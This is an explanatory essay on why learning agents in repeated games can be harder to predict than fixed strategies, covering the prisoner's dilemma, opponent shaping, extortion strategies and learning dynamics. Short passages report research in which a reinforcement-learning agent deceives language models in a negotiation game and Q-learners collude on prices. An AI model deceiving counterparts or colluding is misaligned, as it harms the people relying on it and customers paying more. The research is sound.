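# Why learned agents may be harder to predict than fixed strategies

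## What separates a learned agent from a fixed strategy, and what does it mean to predict one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Players can be people, firms or states, and they have often been computer programs since the late 1970s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments between programs. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, trace a large literature back to his result that a very simple rule, tit for tat, could beat far more elaborate ones. People wrote the programs' rules before play began, and anyone could read them.

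Many newer programs learn their behaviour by trial and error, and some keep revising it while they play. People often claim that these learned agents are harder to analyse in advance than fixed strategies, because they adapt to one another, find exploits that nobody listed and settle into patterns of play that nobody designed. How far the claim holds depends on the kind of learned agent and on what one is trying to predict, and both need to be defined for a concrete game.

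### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Payne and Alloui-Cros use, the row player's points first, the game looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

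A player's best response is the strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. Here defecting is the best response whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. If the two players meet just once, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both would earn three times as much by cooperating.

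When a game is repeated, a player can react to what happened earlier. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that maps the history so far to an action, or to a probability for each action. Over five rounds of a game with two actions, a player may face 31 different records of the opponent's earlier moves (1 before the first round, then 2, 4, 8 and 16). A deterministic rule must name one action for each record, so there are 2^31 possible rules, or a little over two billion. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, call the space of repeated-game strategies "immense" and doubt that players survey all of it. They conclude that equilibria are less predictive in complex games, and more predictive when the single round is simple and repeated many times.

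Repeating a game can also add equilibria. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) notes that, by the folk theorem, the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, and it highlights two. In one, both players always defect, while in the other both play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

Whether the tit-for-tat pair is an equilibrium depends on δ, the probability that another round follows the present one. All that matters to tit for tat's opponent is whether it will cooperate or defect next, so the opponent has only three plans to compare. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − δ), defecting throughout earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperating does at least as well as both alternatives, which makes the pair an equilibrium, when δ is at least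 two thirds. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, a match ended after each round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Only the last of these is below the threshold (the calculation ignores their cap of 30 rounds). Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, so knowing the game and assuming rational players gives a list of possible outcomes but no way to choose among them.

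### Computing play between two fixed strategies

Knowing the two rules yields a good deal more. Suppose that tit for tat meets a program that always defects, for five rounds.

| Round | Tit for tat plays | Always defect plays | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
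| Total | | | 4, 9 |

We can work this out without running the programs, and extending the table to a million rounds would bring no surprises. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) gives the general reason. It models a player as a machine with a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. An output function assigns an action to each state, and a transition function picks the next state from the current one and the opponent's move. Always defect needs one state, and tit for tat needs two, one for each move it may have to copy. A rule that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives needs four.

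Two such machines must end in a cycle. If one has m states and the other n, there are only m × n possible pairs of states, so some pair must have repeated by round mn + 1. Each pair determines both actions, and those determine the next pair, so the same sequence then repeats forever. Rubinstein calls the rounds before the repetition the introductory part and the rest the cycle. In the match above, the introductory part is the first round and the cycle is mutual defection. If tit for tat meets suspicious tit for tat, which differs only in defecting in the first round, there is no introductory part. One defects while the other cooperates, and they swap roles every round, so the cycle lasts two rounds and each averages 2.5 points per round.

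Chance makes the calculation only slightly harder. Generous tit for tat, as Payne and Alloui-Cros define it, cooperates one time in ten after its opponent defects. Against always defect, it earns an average of 0.9 points a round after the first round, while its opponent earns 1.4. Any rule that depends only on the previous round can be described by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes. Given these probabilities for both players, one can compute how often each outcome will occur in the long run.

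The cycle argument requires finite memory, but some hand-written rules need unlimited memory. Gradual, another strategy in the same tournaments, answers a defection with as many defections as the opponent has committed so far. In an endless game that count can grow without limit, so no machine with finite memory can follow the rule.

### Four kinds of agent

Hand-written rules remain the standard opponents in experiments because their behaviour is known. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen of them in its cooperation games, so that every language model faces the same opponent and the comparison isn't confounded by the opponent adapting. Only the rule stays the same across models, though. Tit for tat's moves will differ from match to match because they copy the model's.

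A frozen policy is a strategy produced by a learning process that has since stopped ("policy" is the usual word for a strategy in machine learning). Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, using search methods that keep and vary whatever scores well. The trained strategies won standard tournaments against the whole collection. During a match, a frozen policy is a fixed strategy, an unchanging map from histories to actions. It differs from tit for tat because no person chose the map, and the map is often harder to understand.

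A learner, by contrast, changes its strategy during play in response to what happens. The commonest kind relies on reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that have paid well. Q-learning, a widely used version, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, the agent updates the estimate:

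new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest estimate in s′)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the state can simply be the outcome of the last round. With four outcomes and two actions, the agent's table has eight numbers. If all eight start at zero and α is 0.1, a first defection against a cooperator earns 5 points and raises one entry to 0.5, after which the agent favours defecting in that state. Switching off the updates and random trials makes the agent always take the higher-valued action in each state. Apart from the opening move, there are only sixteen such frozen policies, each easy to read. One is Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats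 its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1. But while the agent is still learning, it can switch from one of these policies to another, and the timing depends partly on the opponent's behaviour.

Language models can change their behaviour in response to the text they are given, while their parameters, the weights set by training, stay the same. This is called in-context adaptation. In the experiments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, each request for a move contained the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the record of moves against the current opponent. The models had no other memory. They were told to give their reasoning and then a single letter, and their reasoning often includes a guess at the opponent's strategy. The players in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens* (2025) similarly receive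 the earlier turns as a series of chat messages. According to the same paper, a prompt praising defection would probably bias the results, which suggests that the wording of the instructions is also an input, one that tit for tat does not have.

A language model with constant weights and instructions is formally a fixed strategy too, since it assigns a probability to each action given a history. But there are too many possible histories to test them all. Twenty rounds with four possible outcomes each have 4^20 possible histories, about a trillion, and the only practical way to learn how the model responds to one is to run it, usually several times because the output is partly random.

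### A learner is also a fixed program

If a language model that is still adapting counts as a fixed strategy, so must a Q-learner, because its update formula never changes. Someone with the code, the starting estimates, the random draws and the full record of play could compute its next move as surely as tit for tat's. In *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, Young (2016) describes learning rules in this form, as functions from a state to a probability distribution over the next action. In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) treat the algorithm itself as the player's choice and ask how much a player could gain by dropping it while the others keep using it, much as one asks whether a player would gain by abandoning an equilibrium strategy.

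One of Payne and Alloui-Cros's "classic" strategies is a borderline case, because a person wrote every line of it but it learns about its opponent. This Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of four hypotheses about its opponent (tit for tat, always cooperate, always defect, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after). It revises the probabilities after every move and plays the best response to the most likely hypothesis.

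An unchanging rule underlies both fixed strategies and learned agents, so its presence can't distinguish them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a better distinction. It describes a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of variables that change over time according to equations, and the contrast lies in which things are variables. For non-adaptive agents, the variables are the actions and the state of the environment, while the strategies are fixed, along with parameters such as the weights of a neural network. For adaptive agents, the strategies are also variables, and the learning algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate, stay fixed.

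On this view, learned agents and fixed strategies differ only in degree, in two ways. The first is how much state an agent carries from round to round. Tit for tat carries one bit, while the Q-learner carries eight 64-bit estimates, which can take 2^512 combinations, a 155-digit number. Rubinstein's argument still applies to two such learners on a digital computer with finite memory, so they must eventually repeat themselves. But the cycle may take longer than the age of the universe to appear, so knowing that it exists doesn't help predict their play.

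The other part is how strongly that state depends on the other players. A program that cooperates or defects according to the binary digits of π would need a growing amount of memory, but its state wouldn't depend on its opponent at all. Tit for tat's state depends entirely on its opponent, but only on the last move. A learner combines a large state with heavy dependence. Early rounds affect its estimates, which guide its later moves, and those moves affect the estimates of any other learner in the game. Size and dependence don't perfectly separate learned agents from hand-written ones, and some short hand-written programs are very hard to analyse.

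### Three kinds of prediction

"Predict" can also mean several things. One task is to forecast the opponent's next action during play, using the history so far. Young defines success at this task precisely. Let p be the forecast at time t, which assigns a probability to each of the opponent's actions, and let q be the probabilities with which the opponent will actually choose. The error is the distance between p and q. A player learns to predict in the strong sense if the error goes to zero with probability one as play continues, and in the weak sense if the average of the squared errors does. By this standard, a forecaster who gives even odds on an opponent that tosses a fair coin has predicted it perfectly, even though guesses at the actual moves would be wrong about half the time.

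Forecasting the long-run outcome from the design is a different task, which has to be done before play starts. The analyst knows the rules of the game and how the agents work, and wants to know which equilibrium or cycle play will end up in and what the average payoffs will be. For two finite machines, the outcome is Rubinstein's cycle. For learners, Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, describes a branch of game theory that works out which equilibria various simple learning mechanisms lead to, and warns that a badly chosen learning algorithm will make a system's behaviour unpredictable. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the other. For example, no one can predict the coin-tossing program's next move, but its long-run average against always defect is exactly half a point a round.

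An engineer or a regulator may need only a bound on the worst case, a guarantee that holds whatever the other players do. Tit for tat has such a guarantee. It falls five points behind when the opponent defects against its cooperation, then defects until the opponent cooperates, which recovers the five points. It is therefore always either level or five points behind, however long the match and whatever the opponent does. Learners can have guarantees too. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, and Young describes a simple learning rule, regret matching, under which a player's average regret approaches zero regardless of how the others play. This kind of guarantee isn't enough to predict a player's next action.

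### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in hand, the claim about learned agents becomes an argument with three premises.

1. Learners revise their strategies in response to one another, so the strategy in use late in a game need not be the one that an analyst examined at the start.
2. Trial and error finds loopholes, ways to score well that the rules or the reward allow and the designer did not intend.
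3. Agents that learn alongside one another can settle into equilibria that none of their designers chose.
4. Therefore learned agents are harder to predict in advance than fixed strategies.

Adaptation is most likely to undermine predictions of an agent's next action. Past moves are a good guide to an opponent that follows a fixed rule, but they are less reliable when the rule is changing. If the forecaster is also a player, the forecast changes the behavior being predicted. As Young puts it, among learners "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned", because each player acts on what it has learned and the other player observes those actions.

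Loopholes put worst-case bounds at risk. If a designer derives a guarantee by listing the ways an agent might behave, the guarantee covers only the behaviors on that list. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a game in which two agents exchange messages about who holds the better hand and then propose how to divide ten coins. An honest message lets the coins go to the player who values them more, but the rules don't forbid lying. In the transcripts, an agent trained by reinforcement learning makes a deceptive claim, and two OpenAI models that are not learning, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-120b, accept both the claim and the accompanying proposal.

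Learned agents can settle into a long-run equilibrium that nobody planned. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learners playing against copies of themselves learn Pavlov, a policy that sustains cooperation, though the algorithm contains no instruction to cooperate. Their learning can also come to rest at always defecting. If the players are firms and cooperating means keeping prices high, their cooperation is collusion, and customers pay more.

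The premises also cover different agents. Adaptation during play applies to learners that are still updating and to language models, which adapt through the text they read, but not to frozen policies, which no longer revise anything. Loopholes and unplanned equilibria can arise in training and stay in the policy after learning stops, so they apply to frozen policies too, even those simple enough to analyse exactly, as economists have done with some frozen pricing policies.

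## What changes when agents revise their strategies during play?

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each learns what to charge by trial and error. If firm B never changed its price, firm A could try different prices until it found the best one. But B is learning too, and A's experiments affect what B finds profitable. By the time A has worked out how to respond to B's price, B may have changed it. *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents* (Vidal and Durfee, 2003) calls this the moving target function problem.

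### How close can a learner get to a moving target?

Vidal and Durfee track how often an agent is wrong. At each step, every agent sees the state of the world and takes the action that its current strategy assigns to that state. Its target is the action that would be best given the other agents' current strategies, and its error, e, is the probability that it takes some other action. Four rates determine how the error changes from one step to the next:

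- The change rate c is the probability that the agent replaces a wrong action with a different one.
- The learning rate l is the probability that it replaces a wrong action with the right one, so l can't exceed c. (This isn't the α of Q-learning, although raising α tends to raise both l and c.)
- The retention rate r is the probability that it keeps a right action.
- The volatility v is the probability that the target moves.

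If the agent has k actions to choose from, its expected error at the next step is:

next e = 1 − r + v(kr − 1)/(k − 1) + e × [r − l + v(k(l − r) + l − c)/(k − 1)]

The equation assumes that new actions and new targets are drawn at random from the alternatives, and that the target is equally likely to change whether the agent was right or wrong.

Suppose an agent with 20 actions always changes a wrong action (c = 1), finds the right one 30 per cent of the time (l = 0.3) and never gives up a right one (r = 1). If the target never moves, the equation reduces to next e = 0.7e, and the error falls towards zero. If the target moves one step in five (v = 0.2), the equation becomes next e = 0.2 + 0.545e. An initial error of 0.95 then falls to 0.72, 0.59 and 0.52 over the next three steps and converges to 0.44, so an agent that would master a fixed opponent keeps choosing wrongly 44 per cent of the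 time.

The volatility comes from the other agents' learning. Vidal and Durfee define the impact I of one agent on another as the probability that a change in the first agent's action changes the second agent's target. For two identical agents with r = 1, the volatility is I × c × e. When errors are small, the next error is roughly (1 − l + I × c) × e, so errors die out if I × c is less than l and grow if it is greater. This is why a slight increase in impact can keep two learners from ever settling, and why Vidal and Durfee find an abrupt transition when they plot the final error against the two agents' impacts.

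Vidal and Durfee tested the equation on a simulated market with one buyer and two sellers. Each seller used reinforcement learning to choose among 20 prices. A seller's error began at 0.5, in some cases rose for a while, and then fell almost to zero as the price reached the sellers' marginal cost, though pricing agents do not always end up there. The equation reproduced these curves fairly well, but Vidal and Durfee had to find the sellers' learning and change rates by experiment because they could not formally derive them from the learning algorithm's settings. The equation predicts how often a seller will be wrong, but not which price it will charge.

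Quick learning can even cause the trouble. Suppose two agents each want to take the same action as the other, and each always switches to the action that would have matched on the previous step. If they start with different actions, they will swap actions on every step and never match. An agent facing such a partner does best to stop learning, because if it repeats its action, the partner will match it on the next step.

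### Players that model each other

Agents in Vidal and Durfee's framework react to what has just happened. The players in Taiji and Ikegami's *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998) look further ahead. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player trained a small neural network to predict the opponent's next move from the player's own last move, and retrained it after every round, giving more weight to recent rounds. The player then used the network to predict the opponent's replies to every possible sequence of its own next ten moves, and played the first move of the sequence with the highest predicted score.

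This player did well against fixed strategies. After ten preset opening moves against tit for tat, its network represented the rule perfectly, and the player cooperated for at least the next hundred rounds. Against tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, it learned to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which exploits the rule without triggering punishment.

Taiji and Ikegami then matched two of these players, after training each to model the other as a tit-for-tat player. Cooperation soon broke down. Within ten rounds, the players' models no longer represented a clear rule. They occasionally returned to one and then lost it again, while the moves followed no simple pattern. After 210 rounds, both players were defecting permanently. Less capable learners, with smaller networks, settled after only 90 rounds, because their cruder models came sooner to represent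 the opponent as one that always defects.

According to Taiji and Ikegami, many different models fit the same short history about equally well, so a few new moves can make a player switch models. The switch changes its behaviour and gives the opponent something new to explain. A more sophisticated player, which modelled how its opponent modelled it, kept up a profitable collaboration with the simpler player for 50 rounds, defecting as often as it could without ending it. Then its model went wrong, and both players ended up defecting.

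The paper presents individual runs rather than statistics over many, so it shows that long, irregular transients can happen but not how common they are. The moves along the way were hard to predict, but the final state was the same in every pairing of these learners. That state depended on how they learned. In related simulations, where players modelled each other as finite machines and stopped learning once a model was nearly perfect, several cooperative outcomes became stable.

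### Why perfect players can fail to predict each other

All of these learners were imperfect, but better ones would not always succeed. Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games even perfectly rational players fail to predict each other's behavior.

Foster and Young's main example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with even odds. They add a small random amount to every payoff, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins. Each player knows the range and its own payoffs, but not the other's payoffs. The players repeat the game forever and see every action.

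The theorem requires only that each player's strategy maximise its expected payoff given its forecasts. The players can start with any beliefs, forecast by any method that uses the record of play, and care about the future a great deal or not at all. If the random amounts in the payoffs are small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, even in the weak sense that the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

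For players who care only about the present round, the argument runs as follows.

1. A player whose forecast makes heads even slightly better than tails must play heads for certain.
2. If A is certain to play heads, a B that predicts well will play tails for certain. But an A that predicts well would foresee this and play tails instead. No pair of certain actions survives this reasoning, so if both players predict well, both must be randomising.
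3. A rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose that A earns 1.03 for matching on heads and 0.98 for matching on tails, and loses 1 for a mismatch. It is then indifferent only if it forecasts that B will play heads with a probability of exactly 198/401, or about 0.494.
4. Ten rounds can produce 4^10 different records, just over a million, so A's method can make at most that many different forecasts for the eleventh round. A's payoffs say nothing about B's, so the method can't be tuned to them. Since the payoffs come from a continuous range, the probability that any of the forecasts makes A exactly indifferent is zero. The same holds after any other number of rounds.
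5. Neither player randomises, therefore, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

The argument is harder to make for patient players, because they could follow complicated conditional plans that involve no randomising and are sometimes predictable. Foster and Young show that the same problem still arises. If both players forecast accurately over a long stretch, neither can expect to earn much more than zero, since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. But if one player's next move were nearly certain, its opponent could earn more than that. Both must therefore randomise throughout the stretch, which again requires them to be indifferent between moves, and this has zero probability.

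Foster and Young's proof assumes that players maximise exactly, so it doesn't apply directly to a Q-learner that occasionally acts at random. Whether prediction fails also depends on the game. The prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium in which both players' actions are certain, and Taiji and Ikegami's players predicted each other correctly once they reached it. Foster and Young extend their result to every finite game, but only if the random amounts added to the payoffs can take any value, as they can under a normal distribution. Such amounts will occasionally turn the game into something like matching pennies. The extension guarantees only a positive probability that prediction fails.

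Foster and Young also stress that the players are the ones who can't predict each other. An outside observer may still find regularities in their average behaviour. In fictitious play, for example, each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action as often as it has in the past, and plays the best response. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails under this rule approach the equilibrium, even though neither player learns to predict the other's next move.

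### The grain of truth

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this one. In 1993, as Foster and Young recount, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied rational players who start with a probability for each strategy the opponent might use in the repeated game and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If each player gives any positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy, then with probability one both learn to predict each other's play. Kalai and Lehrer call this condition a grain of truth.

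John Nachbar replied in 1997 that the condition may be very hard to satisfy. Suppose that each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and considers every possible bias. After each round, each player updates its estimate of the bias and plays the best response, which is almost always to choose heads or tails with certainty. Each player is therefore following a rule that switches between heads and tails as its estimate changes, and no such rule was among the strategies that the opponent considered. Nachbar argued that in games of this kind it is difficult to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses to those beliefs.

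The two theorems differ because Kalai and Lehrer assume a grain of truth, while Foster and Young allow any beliefs. Since both theorems are correct, the grain of truth must be missing for almost every draw of payoffs in Foster and Young's games.

The condition is much easier to meet against a fixed strategy. The Bayesian agent in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments considers four hypotheses, one of which is tit for tat, so its beliefs contain a grain of truth whenever its opponent plays tit for tat. If it plays a copy of itself, the opponent's actual rule isn't on the list. Adding that rule would change the agent, and its copy would then follow yet another rule.

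### Steering a learner

Foster and Young's players see only each other's actions. An opponent that also knows how a learner updates its strategy can do much better, because it can predict the learner's next update and influence it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* turns this idea into a learning rule, LOLA.

Let V1 and V2 be the two players' expected total payoffs, and let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that describe their strategies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these are the five cooperation probabilities of a rule that looks back one round. An ordinary "naive" learner treats its opponent as part of the scenery and moves θ1 in whichever direction raises V1 fastest:

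change in θ1 = s × ∂V1/∂θ1

Here s is the size of the step. A LOLA player assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own, of size η, and adds a second term:

s × η × (∂V1/∂θ2) × (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)

The first bracket is how much player 1 would gain from a shift in player 2's strategy, and the second is how far player 1 can alter player 2's next shift. The LOLA player therefore gives up some immediate payoff if doing so will teach its opponent to play in a way that benefits the LOLA player more.

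In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners learned to defect in every situation and averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA players averaged −1.06, in most cases by playing tit for tat. When a LOLA player met a naive learner, the LOLA player averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner scored higher than naive learners did against each other, but lower than the LOLA player, which was steering its learning.

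LOLA looks only one step ahead and, in its basic form, needs access to the opponent's parameters. The paper also tests a version that estimates the opponent's strategy from its moves. In the test game, two agents collect coins, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose two points. LOLA players with full access took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those that had to estimate. LOLA also assumes that its opponent is naive, which is wrong when the opponent is another LOLA player. *COLA* (2022), a follow-up that addresses this inconsistency, calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because their updates assume they can shape their opponents without having to adapt in return.

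### Extortion

A steering player doesn't have to be fair. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, called zero-determinant extortion, which tie the two players' payoffs together on terms that favour the extortioner. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one player defects), consider a rule that cooperates with the following probabilities:

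- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after only the opponent defected
- 7/26 after only the extortioner defected
- 0 after both defected

Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's long-run average exceeds 1 point a round by three times as much as the opponent's does.

| How often the opponent cooperates | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
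| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A learner that changes its strategy to earn higher payoffs will move down this table. It gains at every step and ends up cooperating unconditionally for 1.91 points a round, well short of the 3 that mutual cooperation would bring. The extortioner uses a fixed strategy that can be written on one line, and it can exploit the learner only because the learner adapts. It can't exploit a program that always defects, although both then earn only 1 point a round.

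Press and Dyson derived these strategies mathematically. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a learner that discovered extortion by itself. M-FOS treats each complete repeated game as a single move in a larger game. Before each of these moves, it receives both players' current strategies and chooses its own next one, while the opponent takes one ordinary learning step. After 100 moves, M-FOS adjusts how it chooses strategies to raise its total payoff. It can therefore steer an opponent over many updates without knowing the formula behind them. Against naive learners, it learned zero-determinant extortion, which Lu and colleagues believe no earlier method had done. It also learned to exploit LOLA.

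A victim could in principle resist by punishing the extortioner until it changed its strategy, and M-FOS players did learn to cooperate when they played each other. This required a training schedule that began with only naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS players. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on where the players start.

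### Cooperation from varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) have since obtained cooperation without giving either player a special mechanism for steering the other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random cooperation probabilities. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they were facing, so they had to infer it from the moves. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms.

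Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages to find out why. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent within a game and switch to the best response. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each one's attempts to extort pushed the other towards cooperating, first within a game and then, as the weights changed, from one game to the next.

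The frozen agent in the second stage was formally a fixed strategy, but it remembered the whole game and adjusted to its opponent during play, much as a language model adapts in context. That was enough to make it exploitable. Others can therefore still steer an agent after its learning is switched off if it has already learned to adapt.

The agents in the paper were small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, and they played only the prisoner's dilemma. VentureBeat wrote that the technique trains a large language model (LLM) agent, but whether the result carries over to LLMs is still to be shown.

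The outcome also depended on training details that might seem harmless to someone reading the agents' code. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from the pool, the agents learned to defect. They also defected when the fixed strategies stayed in but each agent was told at the start whom it was facing. An agent with this information had no need to learn to adapt during the game, and others can't extort an agent that doesn't adapt. When the researchers repeated the final stage with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Whether a pair did so depended on the random seed, even with the same code and opponents.

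## Do learning agents settle down, cycle or become chaotic?

Theorists who want to forecast the outcome of learning before play begins usually start with learners simpler than Weis and colleagues' neural networks, so that they can write down every step. The standard one is multiplicative weights. A player keeps a weight for each action and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it updates all the weights:

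new weight of an action = old weight × e^(η × the action's payoff)

Here η is the step size, and an action's payoff is what it earns on average against the opponent's current probabilities. As η shrinks, the path of the probabilities approaches a smooth curve that obeys the replicator equation:

rate of change of x = x × (the action's payoff − the player's average payoff)

where x is the probability of the action. Biologists use the same equation to describe how competing species grow or decline as shares of a population. Neither rule, in this form, involves any chance, so the starting probabilities determine the whole path.

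### Matching pennies, round by round

Take matching pennies, with A trying to match the coins, and let the loser of each round pay the winner a point. Suppose that η is 1, and that A starts by showing heads with a probability of 0.6 and B with a probability of 0.5. Heads then earns B an average of −0.2 and tails earns 0.2. B multiplies its weight for heads by e^(−0.2), about 0.82, and its weight for tails by e^0.2, about 1.22, so its probability of heads falls to 0.82/(0.82 + 1.22), or 0.40. A's two actions earn the same against a fair coin, so A stays at 0.6. Repeating the calculation gives:

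| Round | A's probability of heads | B's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

A keeps shifting toward the side of the coin B favors, while B keeps shifting away from the side A favors, so their strategies circle the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) in ever wider loops. By round 24, B shows tails with a probability of about 1 in 44,000.

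The spiral widens because the steps are finite. If the players choose heads with probabilities p and q, the replicator equation keeps the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant, so play follows the same closed loop forever. On a plot of the players' log odds, each step of multiplicative weights moves along a tangent to the current loop and lands outside it. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it.

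*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that in almost all two-player zero-sum games, not just matching pennies, multiplicative weights does not stay near the equilibrium. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that under a random version of the rule, play concentrates around combinations in which each player chooses one action with near certainty, whereas at equilibrium they would randomise. For long stretches each player does almost the same thing every round, so an observer could forecast many individual moves quite well.

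### Averages and regret

The averages behave better. Over the ten rounds in the table, A's probability of heads averages 0.54 and B's 0.61, and both averages approach a half as play continues. Each time B leans towards heads, the logarithm of A's odds on heads rises in proportion, which leads to an exact relation over T rounds:

B's average probability of heads − 1/2 = (change in the logarithm of A's odds)/(4ηT)

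The odds become more extreme with every cycle, but each cycle also takes longer, so the logarithm of the odds grows only about as fast as √T, where T is the number of rounds. The gap is at most about 0.7/√T, or 0.02 after 1,000 rounds.

Regret extends this result to other games. With a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate, multiplicative weights brings a player's average regret to zero whatever the opponents do. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives a bound on total regret in continuous time. For a replicator player with 50 actions that starts from equal probabilities, the bound is about 3.9 points (the natural logarithm of 50), however long the game lasts.

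If every player's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies with which the players use each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies then also approach a Nash equilibrium, because neither player could have done better with any one action against the other's average strategy.

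In other games the guarantee can be very weak. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs no-regret learners whose play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium made up entirely of strictly dominated actions, each of which earns less than some alternative whatever the other players do. This is possible because regret compares an agent's whole record with playing a single action throughout, and different bad actions can have different better alternatives. A regulator who knew that every agent had no regret couldn't rule out such an outcome.

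### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that even the averages can fail to settle at an equilibrium. His counterexample is a family of games with three actions per player, and one member of the family has these payoffs (row player first):

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses all three actions with equal probability and earns 1 on average. Suppose the players start at (A, a). The column player does better by switching to b, and then the row player does better by switching to B. Further switches of this kind take them from (B, b) through (B, c), (C, c) and (C, a) back to (A, a). They never visit the three combinations that pay nothing, so their payoffs add up to 3 in every round, compared with an average of 2 in equilibrium.

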